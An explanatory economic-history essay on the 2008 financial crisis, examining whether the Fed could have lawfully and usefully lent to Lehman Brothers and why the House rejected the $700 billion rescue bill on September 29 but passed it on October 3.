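The Fed may have been able to rescue Lehman Brothers without new powers from Congress, contrary to what the officials' argument assumes. If Section 13(3), the Fed's emergency lending clause, allowed a loan large enough for Lehman to open for business on September 15, preventing the bankruptcy did not require a vote in Congress. In that case, officials would have lacked either the will to lend that weekend or the foresight to see what a bankruptcy would do. The Treasury would still have needed Congress to recapitalize the banking system, which a loan to one firm could not have done.

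### Lehman's last weekend

Lehman's lenders pulled out during the week of September 8, and by Friday the firm had almost no cash. That evening Paulson gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms at the New York Fed. Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, recalls in *Too Big to Fail*, his testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, that Paulson began by saying there would be no public money for Lehman.

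Officials asked the executives to finance Lehman's worst property assets so that a healthier bank could buy the rest. Bank of America withdrew on Saturday and bought Merrill Lynch instead. Barclays, a British bank, reached a tentative deal the same day, and the Wall Street firms agreed to finance the $30 billion to $40 billion of assets that Barclays did not want.

The deal collapsed on Sunday morning. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations at once, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote first. Organizing the vote would have taken 30 to 60 days, and the British regulator refused to waive the requirement. *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball 2016), the most detailed case against the officials' account, reports that Baxter then told Lehman's executives that the parent company should file for bankruptcy. It filed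 at 1:45 on Monday morning.

The Fed did keep one part of Lehman going, the New York broker-dealer that traded securities for the firm and its clients. It lent this subsidiary about $28 billion on Monday and $20 billion on each of the next two days, through a program that had been running since March.

### The Fed's facility for securities dealers

The Primary Dealer Credit Facility made overnight loans to the 20 or so banks and investment banks that trade directly with the Fed, to replace repo lenders who left. Suppose a dealer has borrowed $92 overnight against securities worth $100, and the lender refuses to renew. The dealer must repay the $92, but it gets its securities back and can pledge them to the Fed. If the Fed takes the same 8 percent haircut, it lends $92 and the dealer is no worse off. At a haircut of 16.7 percent, the Fed lends only $83.30, and the dealer must find the other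 $8.70 elsewhere.

At first the Fed accepted only safer collateral, such as Treasury bonds and investment-grade corporate debt. On September 14, the day before Lehman failed, it began taking almost anything dealers could use in the main repo market, including shares, junk bonds and whole loans.

### The officials' case against a loan

When Bernanke first explained the decision to senators on September 23, 2008, he said that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" and that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He did not mention collateral. Two weeks later he began to say that Lehman had too little of it, and he has said so ever since. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that colleagues in New York had told him this by the Sunday night. He said that if the Fed had lent anyway, it would have lost tens of billions of dollars and the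 firm would still have failed.

Baxter argues that when Barclays could not provide a guarantee, the Fed could not step in, because the law did not allow a "naked" guarantee with no limit and no collateral behind it. Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees on this point but argues that Lehman could have survived on an ordinary secured loan of limited size. Baxter thinks such a loan would have failed because the Fed would have been lending into "a classic run."

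Geithner gives the clearest idea of how much officials thought the Fed might have had to lend. Only about a fifth of Lehman's roughly $600 billion in liabilities were long-term, so lenders might have pulled out $500 billion. The Fed would then have held assets worth substantially less than the $600 billion at which Lehman had valued them, in a firm whose business was badly damaged. The creditors who left first would have been repaid in full at the expense of those who stayed.

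The answer depends partly on whether the law allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to Lehman and partly on whether a loan would have helped. Officials often treat these as one question, but a loan can be legal without doing any good.

### Was a loan legal?

The only Section 13(3) condition in real dispute is whether Lehman could offer satisfactory security. Ball points to a memo that the Fed's lawyers wrote in October 2008 to justify a program that bought companies' short-term debt. They called the Fed's discretion "extremely broad" and concluded that the Fed could even accept collateral worth less than the loan. Scott Alvarez, the Fed board's general counsel, later summed up the test as "You have to be pretty confident you will be repaid."

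Whether the Fed could have been confident depends on how much Lehman needed and what collateral it could pledge. Ball estimated how much cash Lehman would have lost in the four weeks after September 15 if the run had continued.

| Drain on Lehman's cash | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Repo lenders who refuse to renew | 66 |
| Unsecured debts that fall due | 6 |
| Extra collateral for trading partners in derivatives | 9 |
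| Other commitments | 8 |
| Less cash in hand | −1 |
| **Loan needed** | **88** |

He counted $131 billion of assets that the dealer facility would have accepted as collateral against this need. *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support* (Ball 2018) lowers the estimates to $84 billion of need and at least $114 billion of collateral.

The collateral has to exceed the loan by enough to cover the haircut. The table applies several haircuts to the newer figures.

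| What the Fed assumes about the $114 billion | Cash it would lend | Compared with the $84 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 percent haircut, as for other dealers' shares and corporate bonds | 107 | 23 more |
| 16.7 percent haircut, as for Lehman's broker-dealer after the bankruptcy | 95 | 11 more |
| 26.3 percent haircut | 84 | Just enough |
| Assets worth 10 percent less than Lehman said, then a 16.7 percent haircut | 85 | 1 more |
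| Assets worth 20 percent less than Lehman said, then a 16.7 percent haircut | 76 | 8 less |

So Lehman could have borrowed enough even at the harshest haircut the Fed used, but with little to spare. The loan would have fallen short if Lehman had overvalued the collateral by more than about an eighth of its true worth, or if the run had drained 13 percent more cash than Ball expects. Mortgage assets made up $55 billion of the $131 billion in his earlier list, and investors trusted Lehman's mortgage and property valuations least.

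Some of the collateral the Fed accepted from the broker-dealer that week was also very poor, including about $5 billion of securities that Lehman's own employees called "goat poo." JPMorgan's lawyers later said these securities rested largely on Lehman's own credit. Such collateral loses its value when the borrower fails, which is when the lender needs it. The Fed's willingness to accept it suggests that the Fed was not applying a strict legal standard, but its poor quality also suggests that Lehman's collateral was worth less than it looked.

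Ball has a second argument that does not require guessing the size of the run. Holders of long-term debt cannot demand their money early, so the most that Lehman could have had to pay out was its total debts minus its long-term debts. Its assets would cover a loan of that size as long as

assets > debts − long-term debt,

which is the same as saying that net worth plus long-term debt is above zero. Lehman had $115 billion of long-term debt, so it could have been insolvent by almost that much and still have had enough to pledge.

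Estimates of Lehman's net worth vary enormously. Geithner lists several, and the last column adds the long-term debt to each.

| Who made the estimate | Net worth, billions of dollars | Net worth plus long-term debt |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | −2 to 13 | 113 to 128 |
| The FDIC | −5 | 110 |
| Duff and Phelps, advisers to the bankruptcy court's examiner | −35 | 80 |
| The economists Cline and Gagnon | −200 to −100 | −85 to 15 |

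Only the last estimate leaves the Fed short of collateral, and it does so over most of its range. But the calculation treats every Lehman asset as available to the Fed. Ball reasons that assets already pledged to other lenders would become available as the Fed's money repaid those lenders. Geithner doubts that the Fed could have obtained the assets ahead of other claimants, or that they would have kept their value as the business collapsed.

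The two sides also disagree about how much cash Lehman would have needed in a run. In the worst case, it would have had to pay out $457 billion, close to Geithner's figure. Ball notes that Lehman could have called in $273 billion it had lent in short-term deals, which would have cut the need to $184 billion. His estimate of $88 billion also assumes that lenders holding Treasury bonds as collateral would have stayed, as most did with the broker-dealer. Geithner thinks anyone who could leave would have left.

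The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz replied to Ball in Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*. They leave strict questions of law to others, but think the answer should depend on whether Lehman was solvent, which they doubt. Lehman had shown its books to possible investors around the world for months, and nobody apart from Barclays wanted to buy. They argue that when a central bank lends to an insolvent firm against collateral, it lets short-term lenders escape losses and puts itself ahead of the bondholders. They think choosing winners and losers in this way is a job for elected politicians.

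That objection applies to Ball's second argument, because the $115 billion that would have protected the Fed was the bondholders' money. It shows why a loan might have been unfair, but not that it would have been illegal. The bondholders also did very badly in the bankruptcy.

Legal scholars disagree about how much solvency mattered. Geithner quotes Eric Posner, a law professor, who wrote in 2016 that before the 2010 reforms people understood the Fed to be the lender of last resort for solvent firms only. On this reading, the Fed could not have lent to Lehman if it was insolvent. But Section 13(3) itself had no solvency test until Congress added one in 2010. Mehra, whom Geithner also cites, reaches no firm verdict on Lehman but treats the adequacy of its collateral as a matter for the Fed's discretion.

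### The loans to Bear Stearns and AIG

The Fed's other loans show how it interpreted the same clause when it wanted to lend. In March, before anyone had agreed to buy Bear Stearns, it lent the firm $12.9 billion against $13.8 billion of collateral to get it through to the weekend. It then lent $28.8 billion to Maiden Lane, a company it set up to hold about $30 billion of Bear's mortgage assets and derivatives that JPMorgan did not want.

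JPMorgan agreed to take the first $1.15 billion of losses on the Bear Stearns assets that the Fed financed through Maiden Lane, and the Fed would take the rest. In May 2009 the assets were worth $3.1 billion less than the Fed was owed. They later recovered, and by June 2012 Maiden Lane had repaid the Fed's loan in full. Geithner says the New York Fed had expected a small profit if it held the assets through the recession.

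He had first asked the Treasury to guarantee the Fed against loss, but Paulson's lawyers found no authority for that. Paulson instead wrote a letter supporting the loan and acknowledging that any loss would reduce the profits the Fed hands over to the Treasury. The letter spread the political responsibility but gave the Fed no new legal power.

The loan to AIG on September 16 was larger and harder to judge. The Fed offered up to $85 billion against everything AIG could pledge, chiefly its shares in its insurance companies. Baxter says those shares "fully secured every penny." But two days before the loan, a New York Fed memo had warned that the insurance companies might not be able to cover AIG's shortfall. A group of private banks then declined to lend AIG $75 billion. A JPMorgan executive said they declined because AIG needed more cash than its assets were worth, though New York Fed officials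 said the banks only wanted to save their own capital.

The Fed has never published a value for the collateral, and Ball sued for a list of it and lost. In 2014, testifying in a suit by AIG shareholders over the loan's harsh terms, Geithner said he had seen a "substantial risk that we would lose billions of dollars." He had a reason to stress the risk, just as Baxter had a reason to play it down in 2010. The government eventually committed $185 billion to AIG and made a $23 billion profit.

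| | Bear Stearns (Maiden Lane) | AIG | The loan Ball proposes for Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, billions of dollars | 28.8 | Up to 85 | 84 |
| Collateral | Mortgage assets and derivatives | Mostly shares in insurance companies | Shares, bonds, loans and mortgage assets |
| Collateral's value, billions of dollars | 30 | Never published | At least 114 |
| Length | No fixed end | Two years | Overnight, renewed daily |
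| Buyer for the firm | JPMorgan, which guaranteed its debts | None | None |

Morgan Stanley is a closer comparison to Lehman than Bear Stearns or AIG, because the officials can fairly say that Bear Stearns had a buyer and that AIG had profitable insurance businesses. Morgan Stanley was an investment bank with no buyer, and its lenders were pulling their money. Its borrowing from the Fed's facilities reached $107 billion on September 29. About $2 billion of its collateral was rated CCC or lower, far below investment grade.

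The Fed also gave the surviving firms better access to its loans than Lehman had. On September 21 it let the London subsidiaries of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch borrow from the dealer facility, after refusing the same request from Lehman a week earlier. It had barred Lehman's New York broker-dealer from pledging any collateral it did not already hold on Friday, September 12. Geithner replies, correctly, that no dealer's parent company could borrow from the facility, but this does not explain why Lehman could not move collateral to the subsidiary that was allowed to borrow.

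The Fed could probably have lawfully lent to Lehman. Congress had let the Fed decide what counted as enough security, and the Fed took comparable or greater risks in March and again on September 16. The same discretion also allowed it to refuse the loan.

### Would it have worked?

Geithner thinks a loan to buy time would probably not have helped. Even after JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns, Bear kept losing funding and customers until JPMorgan made its guarantee fully credible. Lehman was bigger, had larger losses and had no buyer.

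Ball does not claim to know how things would have ended, but he thinks every likely outcome was better than a sudden bankruptcy. The Fed could have lent to Lehman while Barclays organized its shareholder vote. Barclays might still have been unable to buy Lehman. Geithner writes that the British authorities later made clear they had thought Lehman too close to insolvency, but their regulator told the bankruptcy examiner that it had no objection in principle.

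Lehman might also have survived on its own. It planned to move its property assets into a separate company and sell most of its investment management business. Bernanke recalls that some people thought this business could fetch $7 billion to $8 billion. After the bankruptcy, most of it sold for $2 billion.

Failing that, Lehman could have closed slowly. On the Sunday afternoon its staff began drafting a six-month liquidation plan that relied on Fed loans. They stopped when they heard that the government wanted a bankruptcy filing that night.

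Swagel takes a position between the two sides and thinks a loan might have bought time for an orderly end, even if it could not have saved the firm. This seems the most plausible view. Even if Lehman had still failed, it could have used a Fed loan to repay the $785 million of its short-term debt held by the money market fund whose losses started a run on such funds. Its trading partners would also have had weeks instead of hours to close their contracts.

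It is much less likely that a loan would have ended the crisis. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz cite an estimate that at the end of July the American financial system was more than $900 billion short of the capital it would need in a crisis. Lehman was not among the ten firms with the largest shortfalls. They conclude that if the Fed had saved Lehman, several larger firms would soon have needed help too. What happened to Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs supports this conclusion. Even with Fed loans and new private investors, both stayed close to failure until the Treasury put capital into them.

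That capital came from EESA, so it is hard to say how much the extra time would have helped. The four weeks in Ball's estimate end on October 13, the day before the Treasury announced the capital injections. But Congress approved the money after seeing Lehman fail, and Ball accepts that Congress might not have created TARP if the firm had survived. If the officials are right about Congress, a successful loan would have hidden the danger and delayed the larger rescue. The delay might have been short, though. AIG had told the New York Fed on September 12 that it would run out of cash in five to ten days, so Congress would soon have faced another emergency.

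### Why did the Fed not lend?

If the law had stopped officials from lending to Lehman, they would probably have discussed it beforehand. Ball went through the emails and memos collected by two official investigations and found months of work on how the Fed might lend to Lehman. He found little about whether Lehman's collateral was sufficient and nothing to suggest that the law forbade a loan.

The most useful of these documents is a New York Fed stress test from May 2008, which simulated a run on Lehman like the one on Bear Stearns. In the test, Lehman ended up $67 billion short of cash. But it also lost $88 billion of repo loans, and the collateral it got back would have been more than enough to borrow the $67 billion from the Fed.

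In July staff discussed using the dealer facility in this way. Parkinson, the Fed economist, was confident at first, but on July 20 he told Bernanke and others that other drains on Lehman's cash would make a rescue "a gamble." A memo that circulated on September 10 and 11 suggested lending for "two months to a year." Late on September 13, about 30 hours before the filing, a lawyer at the Fed's board reported that New York colleagues thought one plan for Lehman's repo funding was workable.

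The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later asked Bernanke for the New York Fed's analysis of the collateral and the size of the shortfall in dollars. He supplied neither, answering that New York officials had told him by phone and that Lehman relied on hundreds of billions of dollars of credit. Alvarez said there had been no time for a written report. Baxter gave a different explanation, writing to the commission that, as far as he knew, the Fed "never seriously considered" such a loan because it would have been "a bridge to nowhere."

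The missing paperwork does not prove much by itself. People decide things by phone during a frantic weekend, and the Fed's lawyers wrote memos to justify the loans it made, not the ones it refused. Baxter's letter is more damaging to the legal explanation, because it suggests that officials had ruled out a loan as pointless and so had no need to work out whether it was legal.

Ball concludes that Paulson made the decision about Lehman, although the law gave it to the Fed alone. The Fed was partly responsible for his influence. Geithner writes that by asking Paulson for a letter in March, the Fed created the expectation that it would ask for the Treasury's support again. Paulson opened the weekend by ruling out public money, so he was unlikely to write a second letter.

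Paulson had political reasons to refuse. After Bear Stearns and the two mortgage companies, Lehman would have been his third big rescue in six months, and he did not want to be "Mr. Bailout." On September 12 Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, told Bernanke that both the Treasury and the Fed were strongly against doing anything beyond lending. Ball thinks politics mattered and officials also underestimated the damage. Bernanke denies underestimating it and says he was "very, very confident" a Lehman failure would be a catastrophe, but that is hard to reconcile with what he told senators on September 23.

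Paulson's refusal was also partly a bargaining position. The Wall Street firms would have offered nothing if they had expected the Fed to pay. Geithner says officials privately told both possible buyers that the government was willing to help them leave some of Lehman's assets behind. So officials were prepared to use public money to complete a sale, but not to keep Lehman going without one.

Hostility to bailouts therefore influenced the outcome without Congress refusing anything. A loan from the dealer facility did not need congressional approval, and Congress could not have blocked one over a weekend. Officials may have feared, reasonably, that angry members would turn down their next request or punish the Fed later by limiting its powers. But they had the same reasons for fear two days later, when the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion without a vote in Congress.

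## Why did the House reject the rescue on 29 September and pass it on 3 October?

According to Swagel, Paulson told his staff on September 17, the day after the AIG loan, that any plan had to be simple enough for markets to understand, overwhelming in size, and explicitly endorsed by Congress. He would not ask the Fed to rescue the whole banking system, and he would not look for loopholes, such as reinterpreting the July housing law to use the $300 billion meant for struggling homeowners. So officials openly asked Congress for help, which they had avoided doing since the spring.

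In the Miller Center's *The worst financial crisis since the Great Depression*, a set of interviews published in 2026, Bush's aides describe his reaction when Paulson told him he needed something like $500 billion to $1 trillion. Bush asked what the other options were, and Paulson said he didn't think there were any. Afterward Bush told two aides that he was "not going to be Herbert Hoover," the president in office when the Depression began.

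### From three pages to a bill

Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on the evening of Thursday, September 18, and asked for authority to buy the assets that made lenders doubt the banks. Stocks had rallied that afternoon after Senator Charles Schumer of New York said a "comprehensive solution" was coming.

On Saturday the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion in a three-page draft law that let the secretary set the terms of each purchase. Section 8 barred courts and agencies from reviewing his decisions. Jane Harman, a California Democrat who later voted for the rescue, summed up the draft in the Congressional Record (2008) as "Dear Congress, please send a $700 billion blank check, love, Hank." Swagel says the Treasury meant it as a starting point, but concedes that sending something so sparse was a mistake.

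Few members said Congress should do nothing. PBS News Hour's *Congress Mulls $700B Financial Rescue Plan; Morgan, Goldman Shift Operations* (2008) reported that Frank wanted limits on executives' pay and promised to move quickly if Paulson agreed to them. Dodd wanted help with foreclosures. Shelby called the plan "the mother of all bailouts," and Bunning said the free market was dead. Paulson wanted a "clean" bill passed quickly. He and Bernanke made their case in public hearings on September 23 and 24.

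The bill that came out of the negotiations kept the $700 billion and added conditions.

| | Treasury draft, September 20 | Bill before the House, September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the money | All at once | $250 billion at once, $100 billion when the president certified a need, and $350 billion unless Congress blocked it |
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Those, and any other financial instrument if financial stability required it |
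| Review by courts | None | The usual review of agency decisions |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress | Frequent reports, audits, a board of senior officials, a special inspector general and a panel chosen by Congress |
| Executive pay | No limits | No new "golden parachutes" (large payoffs for departing executives) at firms that sold over $300 million of assets, and smaller tax deductions for their executives' pay |
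| Taxpayers' share of gains | None | Warrants, which are rights to buy a firm's shares later at a set price |
| Losses after five years | No provision | The president had to propose a way to recover them from the financial industry |

Some of these conditions were weaker than they sounded. Congress could block the last $350 billion only by passing a resolution that the president could veto, although supporters told the House that the Treasury could not spend the money without Congress's consent. The promise to recover losses required the president to send a proposal, but Congress did not have to act on it. The oversight was real, though, and Treasury staff joked that more people would be overseeing the program than running it.

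Other conditions hindered the plan. One barred the Treasury from paying more for a security than the seller had paid. A hedge fund that bought a bank's mortgage securities at 50 could not then sell them to the Treasury at 60, so it had less reason to buy them. Swagel says Treasury staff pointed this out but failed to get the condition changed.

The presidential campaign nearly caused the talks to fail. John McCain, the Republican candidate, suspended his campaign to return to Washington and asked the White House to host a meeting with his opponent, Barack Obama, and the congressional leaders. Keith Hennessey, who ran Bush's National Economic Council, recalls that Obama spoke for the Democrats and was constructive, while McCain passed when his turn came. Republican leaders could not endorse the plan without knowing whether McCain would oppose it. The meeting broke up in shouting. Treasury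 negotiators still reached agreement with the leaders of both parties late on Saturday, September 27.

### The defeat

On September 29, the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. Democrats voted for it by 140 to 95, and Republicans against it by 133 to 65. It would have passed if 12 opponents had switched their votes. ThinkAdvisor's *Asset Repurchase Measure Fails* (2008) reported that opponents called the bill too expensive, designed behind closed doors and likely to fail. During the debate, Speaker Nancy Pelosi blamed "failed Bush economic policies," which probably made it harder for Republicans to vote with her.

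A comparison with HERA, the July housing law, suggests that Democrats were responsible for the defeat, although Republicans usually get the blame and two-thirds of them voted no.

| Votes in favor | HERA, July 23 | Rescue bill, September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 227 | 140 |
| Republicans | 45 | 65 |
| Total | 272 | 205 |

More Republicans voted for the September bill than for HERA in July, but it failed because 87 fewer Democrats supported it. HERA had included housing aid that Democrats wanted. The September compromise dropped much of what they asked for, including their negotiators' proposals to let bankruptcy judges reduce what homeowners owed and to give a fifth of any profits to a fund for affordable housing. Harman said she would have preferred to keep the bankruptcy provision. Restoring it would probably have lost Republican votes, so there may have been no version in late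 September that pleased both sides. Still, the vote totals give some support to critics who think Congress might have passed a different rescue more readily.

The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 8.8 percent that day, its largest one-day fall since the crash of October 1987. Jester and colleagues put the loss at more than $1 trillion.

### What changed in four days

The Senate then passed a larger bill on Wednesday, October 1, by 74 votes to 25. Senators put the rescue inside H.R. 1424, a bill about insurance for mental illness (Gibson Dunn 2008), because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, and the House had passed an earlier version of H.R. 1424 in March.

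The *Legislative Bulletin* (2008), a guide House Republican staff wrote for members before the second vote, describes the rescue provisions as "essentially identical" to those the House had rejected, apart from deposit insurance. The other additions had little to do with banks.

| Addition | What it did | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | Raised the limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor until the end of 2009 | Not estimated |
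| Alternative minimum tax | Spared more than 25 million taxpayers an increase that year | $64.6 billion |
| Expiring tax breaks | Extended credits for research, deductions for state sales taxes and many others | About $42 billion |
| Energy | Extended credits for wind, solar and other alternatives | About $15 billion |
| Disasters | Gave tax relief to victims of recent disasters | About $8 billion |
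| Mental health | Required group health plans that cover mental illness to do so on the same terms as physical illness | $3.9 billion |

The bill also sent money to rural schools and to counties with much federal land. It raised about $42 billion from oil companies, hedge fund managers and others to cover part of the cost. Smaller items included tax breaks for motor racing tracks and makers of children's practice arrows.

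Many House conservatives thought accounting rules were making the crisis worse, because banks had to record securities at the prices they would fetch in a panic. On September 30, separately from the bill, the SEC issued guidance that let firms use their own estimates when a security had no active market, and said that forced sales need not determine its value. According to the guide for members, this might resolve many of their concerns.

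On Friday, October 3, the House passed the Senate's bill by 263 votes to 171. ProPublica's *House Vote 681* gives the split as 172 to 63 among Democrats and 91 to 108 among Republicans. Most House Republicans had now voted twice against their own president's rescue. Bush signed the bill that day.

### Why the House changed its mind

Hennessey credits the fall in the stock market with changing the result. Before the first vote, he says, angry callers told their representatives not to dare bail out Wall Street. Afterward the same people called to say "you fix my 401(k)!" (their retirement savings). He remembers the mood changing over a weekend, which can't be right, since the votes were on the Monday and Friday of the same week. But his basic account is plausible, because about half of American families held stocks, and a fall of 8.8 percent in one day made the losses real to them in a way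 that no hearing could.

If so, the fall influenced Congress through pressure from constituents, and that pressure was not a separate cause. The public still disliked the rescue. Paulson recalls polls from early 2009 in which 90 percent of people opposed it. But by 3 October, voting no had probably become dangerous too.

The effect of the additions is harder to assess. House leaders could have brought the same bill back and relied on fear, so the inclusion of more than $100 billion of tax relief suggests that somebody doubted fear would be enough. Most of the tax package was already popular. The Senate had passed it 93 to 2 the week before, and the House had just passed its own versions of several parts. The additions let members tell voters that they had protected small savers and stopped a tax increase, but the extra spending and new rules for health plans gave some conservatives more reasons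 to vote no.

Endorsements from party leaders had less to do with the change, because the leaders supported the bill both times. Pelosi, the Republican leader John Boehner and their deputies had all voted for it on September 29, and most Republicans voted against it anyway. Leaders may have pushed harder before the second vote.

The market fall looks like the main cause, because it best explains why so many members of both parties switched at once. The bill needed 12 more votes and gained 58, so the Senate's additions may not have been necessary, although nobody knew that when the Senate attached them. Vote totals can't separate the effect of the market fall from that of the additions, since both came in the same four days. Studies of which members switched, covered in the next section, separate them somewhat better.

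### Would Congress have agreed in May?

Hennessey thinks the first vote settles the officials' argument. If Paulson, Bernanke and Geithner had won Bush over and asked Congress for the same program in May or June, he says, there was "not a snowball's chance in hell" of getting it. His best evidence is that the House rejected the program even while the financial system was collapsing.

The House's rejection of the rescue on September 29 is the strongest support the officials have from an actual vote. Members had watched two weeks of panic, and a majority still voted against the rescue. It is hard to believe that the same members would have voted for $700 billion for banks in a quiet month.

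But the argument depends on visible danger being the only difference between May and September. The September vote came five weeks before an election, on a plan that members had first seen nine days earlier. Few people had defended it to the public. Swagel believes that his own post on an economist's blog was the only detailed public answer to the plan's critics, and he accepts the criticism that the Treasury did not try hard enough. A spring request could have been smaller, or come with housing aid. The vote is good evidence of how members would have treated the September plan in May, but much weaker evidence of how they would have treated a different plan.

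Officials had feared that a refusal could itself bring on a crash, and stocks did plunge when the bill failed. But other banks in Europe and America were also in trouble that day, and the Dow Jones index fell another 18 percent in the week after EESA passed. The extra interest banks charged each other for one-month loans, a measure of their distrust, rose from about 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5. Lenders seem to have cared less about the vote than about whether anyone had yet put capital into the banks.

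To get the rescue money, Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the country that its financial system was close to collapse. Families and firms then cut their spending all at once. Swagel thinks the warnings and the sight of Congress struggling to respond must have contributed, though he doesn't claim to know how much. Credit was deteriorating anyway, so the recession would have deepened even without the warnings.

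### Had credit really frozen?

Some House members doubted that there was an emergency, and so did some respected economists. *Facts and Myths about the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Chari, Christiano and Kehoe, 2008), published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis on October 21, too late to affect the vote, argued that common claims about the crisis were myths. The Fed's own totals showed that bank loans to businesses and households had not fallen, and neither had recorded loans between banks. Strong industrial companies were still selling commercial paper, the short-term debt that large firms use to cover daily expenses. About 80 percent of business borrowing took place outside banks anyway.

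They also questioned the usual measure of stress, the gap between the rates banks paid and the rates on government debt. When frightened investors rush to buy government debt, its yield falls, so the gap can widen even if nobody pays more to borrow. They wanted policymakers to say exactly which market had failed and to publish the evidence.

Four economists at the Boston Fed replied three weeks later in *Looking Behind the Aggregates* (Cohen-Cole, Duygan-Bump and colleagues, 2008). They agreed that the totals showed no decline, but argued that the totals hid one. Companies have credit lines, which are promises from a bank to lend up to a set amount on request. A worried company draws on its line while it still can, and the bank has to lend the money.

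Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has $100 in loans. In a normal month, borrowers repay $6 and the bank makes $6 in new loans, so the total stays at $100. In a panic month, borrowers repay $6 and the bank makes only $2 in new loans, but companies draw $9 on old credit lines. The total rises to $105, even though new lending has fallen by two-thirds. Banks also had to keep loans they would once have bundled and sold to investors, which raised their total loans further.

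The Boston economists found similar problems with the other figures. The commercial paper market looked healthy for the safest industrial companies, but weaker ones were struggling. Much of the paper still being sold had to be repaid within days, including as much as 90 percent of the paper backed by loans and other assets after Lehman failed. Quoted interest rates also left out firms that could not borrow at all.

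Later data mostly supported Boston. *Bank lending during the financial crisis of 2008* (Ivashina and Scharfstein, 2010) used records of individual large loans to companies and found that new lending in the last three months of 2008 was 47 percent below the previous quarter. Business loans on banks' books rose by about $100 billion between September and mid-October, and the credit-line withdrawals reported in the press alone totaled $26.8 billion.

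A fall in lending might only mean that companies wanted less credit in a recession. To check this, researchers compared banks that relied on deposits with banks that relied on short-term market funding, which investors were withdrawing. Banks with unusually few deposits made 49 percent fewer loans from August to December than a year earlier, while banks with unusually many made 21 percent fewer. Weak demand alone doesn't readily explain that difference. Even so, "frozen" was too strong a word. Loans for working capital, equipment and other ordinary business purposes fell by only 14 percent in the quarter, and most of the overall drop was in loans for takeovers and similar deals.

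The Minneapolis economists therefore reported the published totals correctly but misinterpreted them. Their mistake helps the officials' case. If specialists inside the Federal Reserve could look at the data in late October and see no collapse in lending, an ordinary member of Congress in September had little to go on except the stock market and the word of Paulson and Bernanke, and would have had even less in May. This lack of evidence also made the Treasury's failure to explain itself more damaging.

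### What members agreed to buy

In October the House approved a power to inject capital that Swagel says it would never have granted openly. That power came from the second half of EESA's definition of "troubled assets." The first half covered only mortgages and related securities dated March 14, 2008, or earlier (govinfo). The secretary could buy anything else under the second half without Congress's consent, but he had to notify it in writing.

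The clause was already in the bill that the House rejected, and the staff guides pointed it out. House Republican staff warned that it "significantly expands" the program, and gave securities backed by car loans and credit card debt as examples. The Senate Republicans' summary, *H.R. 1424* (2008), added student loans. Neither mentioned buying shares in banks, so a member who relied on them would have known that the power was broad but still been surprised when it was first used for that purpose.

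The same House guide supports Swagel's view of Republicans. It objected even to the warrants, which gave the government a right to buy nonvoting shares later, because they might leave it "owning large swaths of the U.S. financial sector." Members who disliked the warrants would hardly have welcomed a plan to spend $250 billion on shares at once.

Democrats were more open to the government taking stakes in rescued firms. *Development of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, a partisan comparison sheet from October 1, criticizes the plan from Frank and Dodd for requiring a stake in every firm that took part. Harman told the House that taxpayers would get a stake like the one the investor Warren Buffett had just bought in Goldman Sachs. Buffett had put in new capital, while the bill promised only warrants on top of asset purchases, but she presented the comparison as a reason to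 vote yes.

Swagel's claim that Congress would never have approved capital injections is too broad, since many Democrats wanted the government to own part of what it rescued. He also predicted, more narrowly, that no House Republican would have voted for an open proposal to inject capital. If he was right, such a bill would have needed 218 of the 235 Democrats. The bill that passed on 3 October, after the market fell, got only 172.

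## What decided how individual members voted?

The 171 House members who voted against the rescue on October 3 had already seen the stock market fall and heard the officials' warnings. Economists have tried to explain the votes by comparing them with members' past records, districts, donors and personal investments. Some of these influences were in place in the spring of 2008, and others appeared only with the losses of September. The more the September losses mattered, the stronger is the officials' argument that a decisive rescue was not politically possible before the crash.

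### How to score a member's ideology

Most of the studies use DW-Nominate, a score that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from members' past votes. Suppose Congress votes on a small, a medium and a large spending bill. Ann votes for all three, Bob for the small and medium ones, and Carol only for the small one. These votes are enough to place the three members in order on a line.

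The method assumes that members usually, but not always, vote for the outcome closer to their own position. A computer then searches for the positions that make the actual votes most likely. Each member's position is a score, and a higher score means a more conservative member. In 2008 the average House Democrat scored −0.41 and the average Republican 0.55.

The score describes only how members vote, so members who vote conservatively out of conviction get the same score as members who do it to please a conservative district. The score is also hard to separate from party, because the gap between the two parties' average scores is about five times the typical spread within either party.

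### Mortgage defaults and the July housing law

*The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009) is the most detailed study of both laws. It uses credit records to estimate the share of each district's mortgage debt that was at least 30 days overdue at the end of 2007. Only three House Democrats voted against HERA, the July housing law, so the paper tries to explain the votes of the 194 Republicans.

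The mortgage default rate averaged 5.5 percent in Republican districts. An increase of one standard deviation (1.9 points) made a Republican about 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote for HERA. Ideology probably doesn't explain this, since Republicans' ideology scores had almost no correlation with default rates. Members responded to the rise in defaults since 2005, not to the earlier level. They did not respond to overdue credit cards and car loans, which HERA did not address.

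Members paid most attention to the voters they needed for reelection. In districts where Republican and Democratic voters lived in neighborhoods with clearly different default rates, Republican members responded to defaults among Republicans. The effect of defaults on a member's vote roughly doubled for those who had won in 2006 by less than 4 points, although only 18 districts were that close.

Conservative members responded less to defaults. The same 1.9-point difference in defaults raised the chance of a yes vote by 11 points for a Republican of average ideology, by 21 points for one who was a standard deviation less conservative, and by almost nothing for one who was a standard deviation more conservative.

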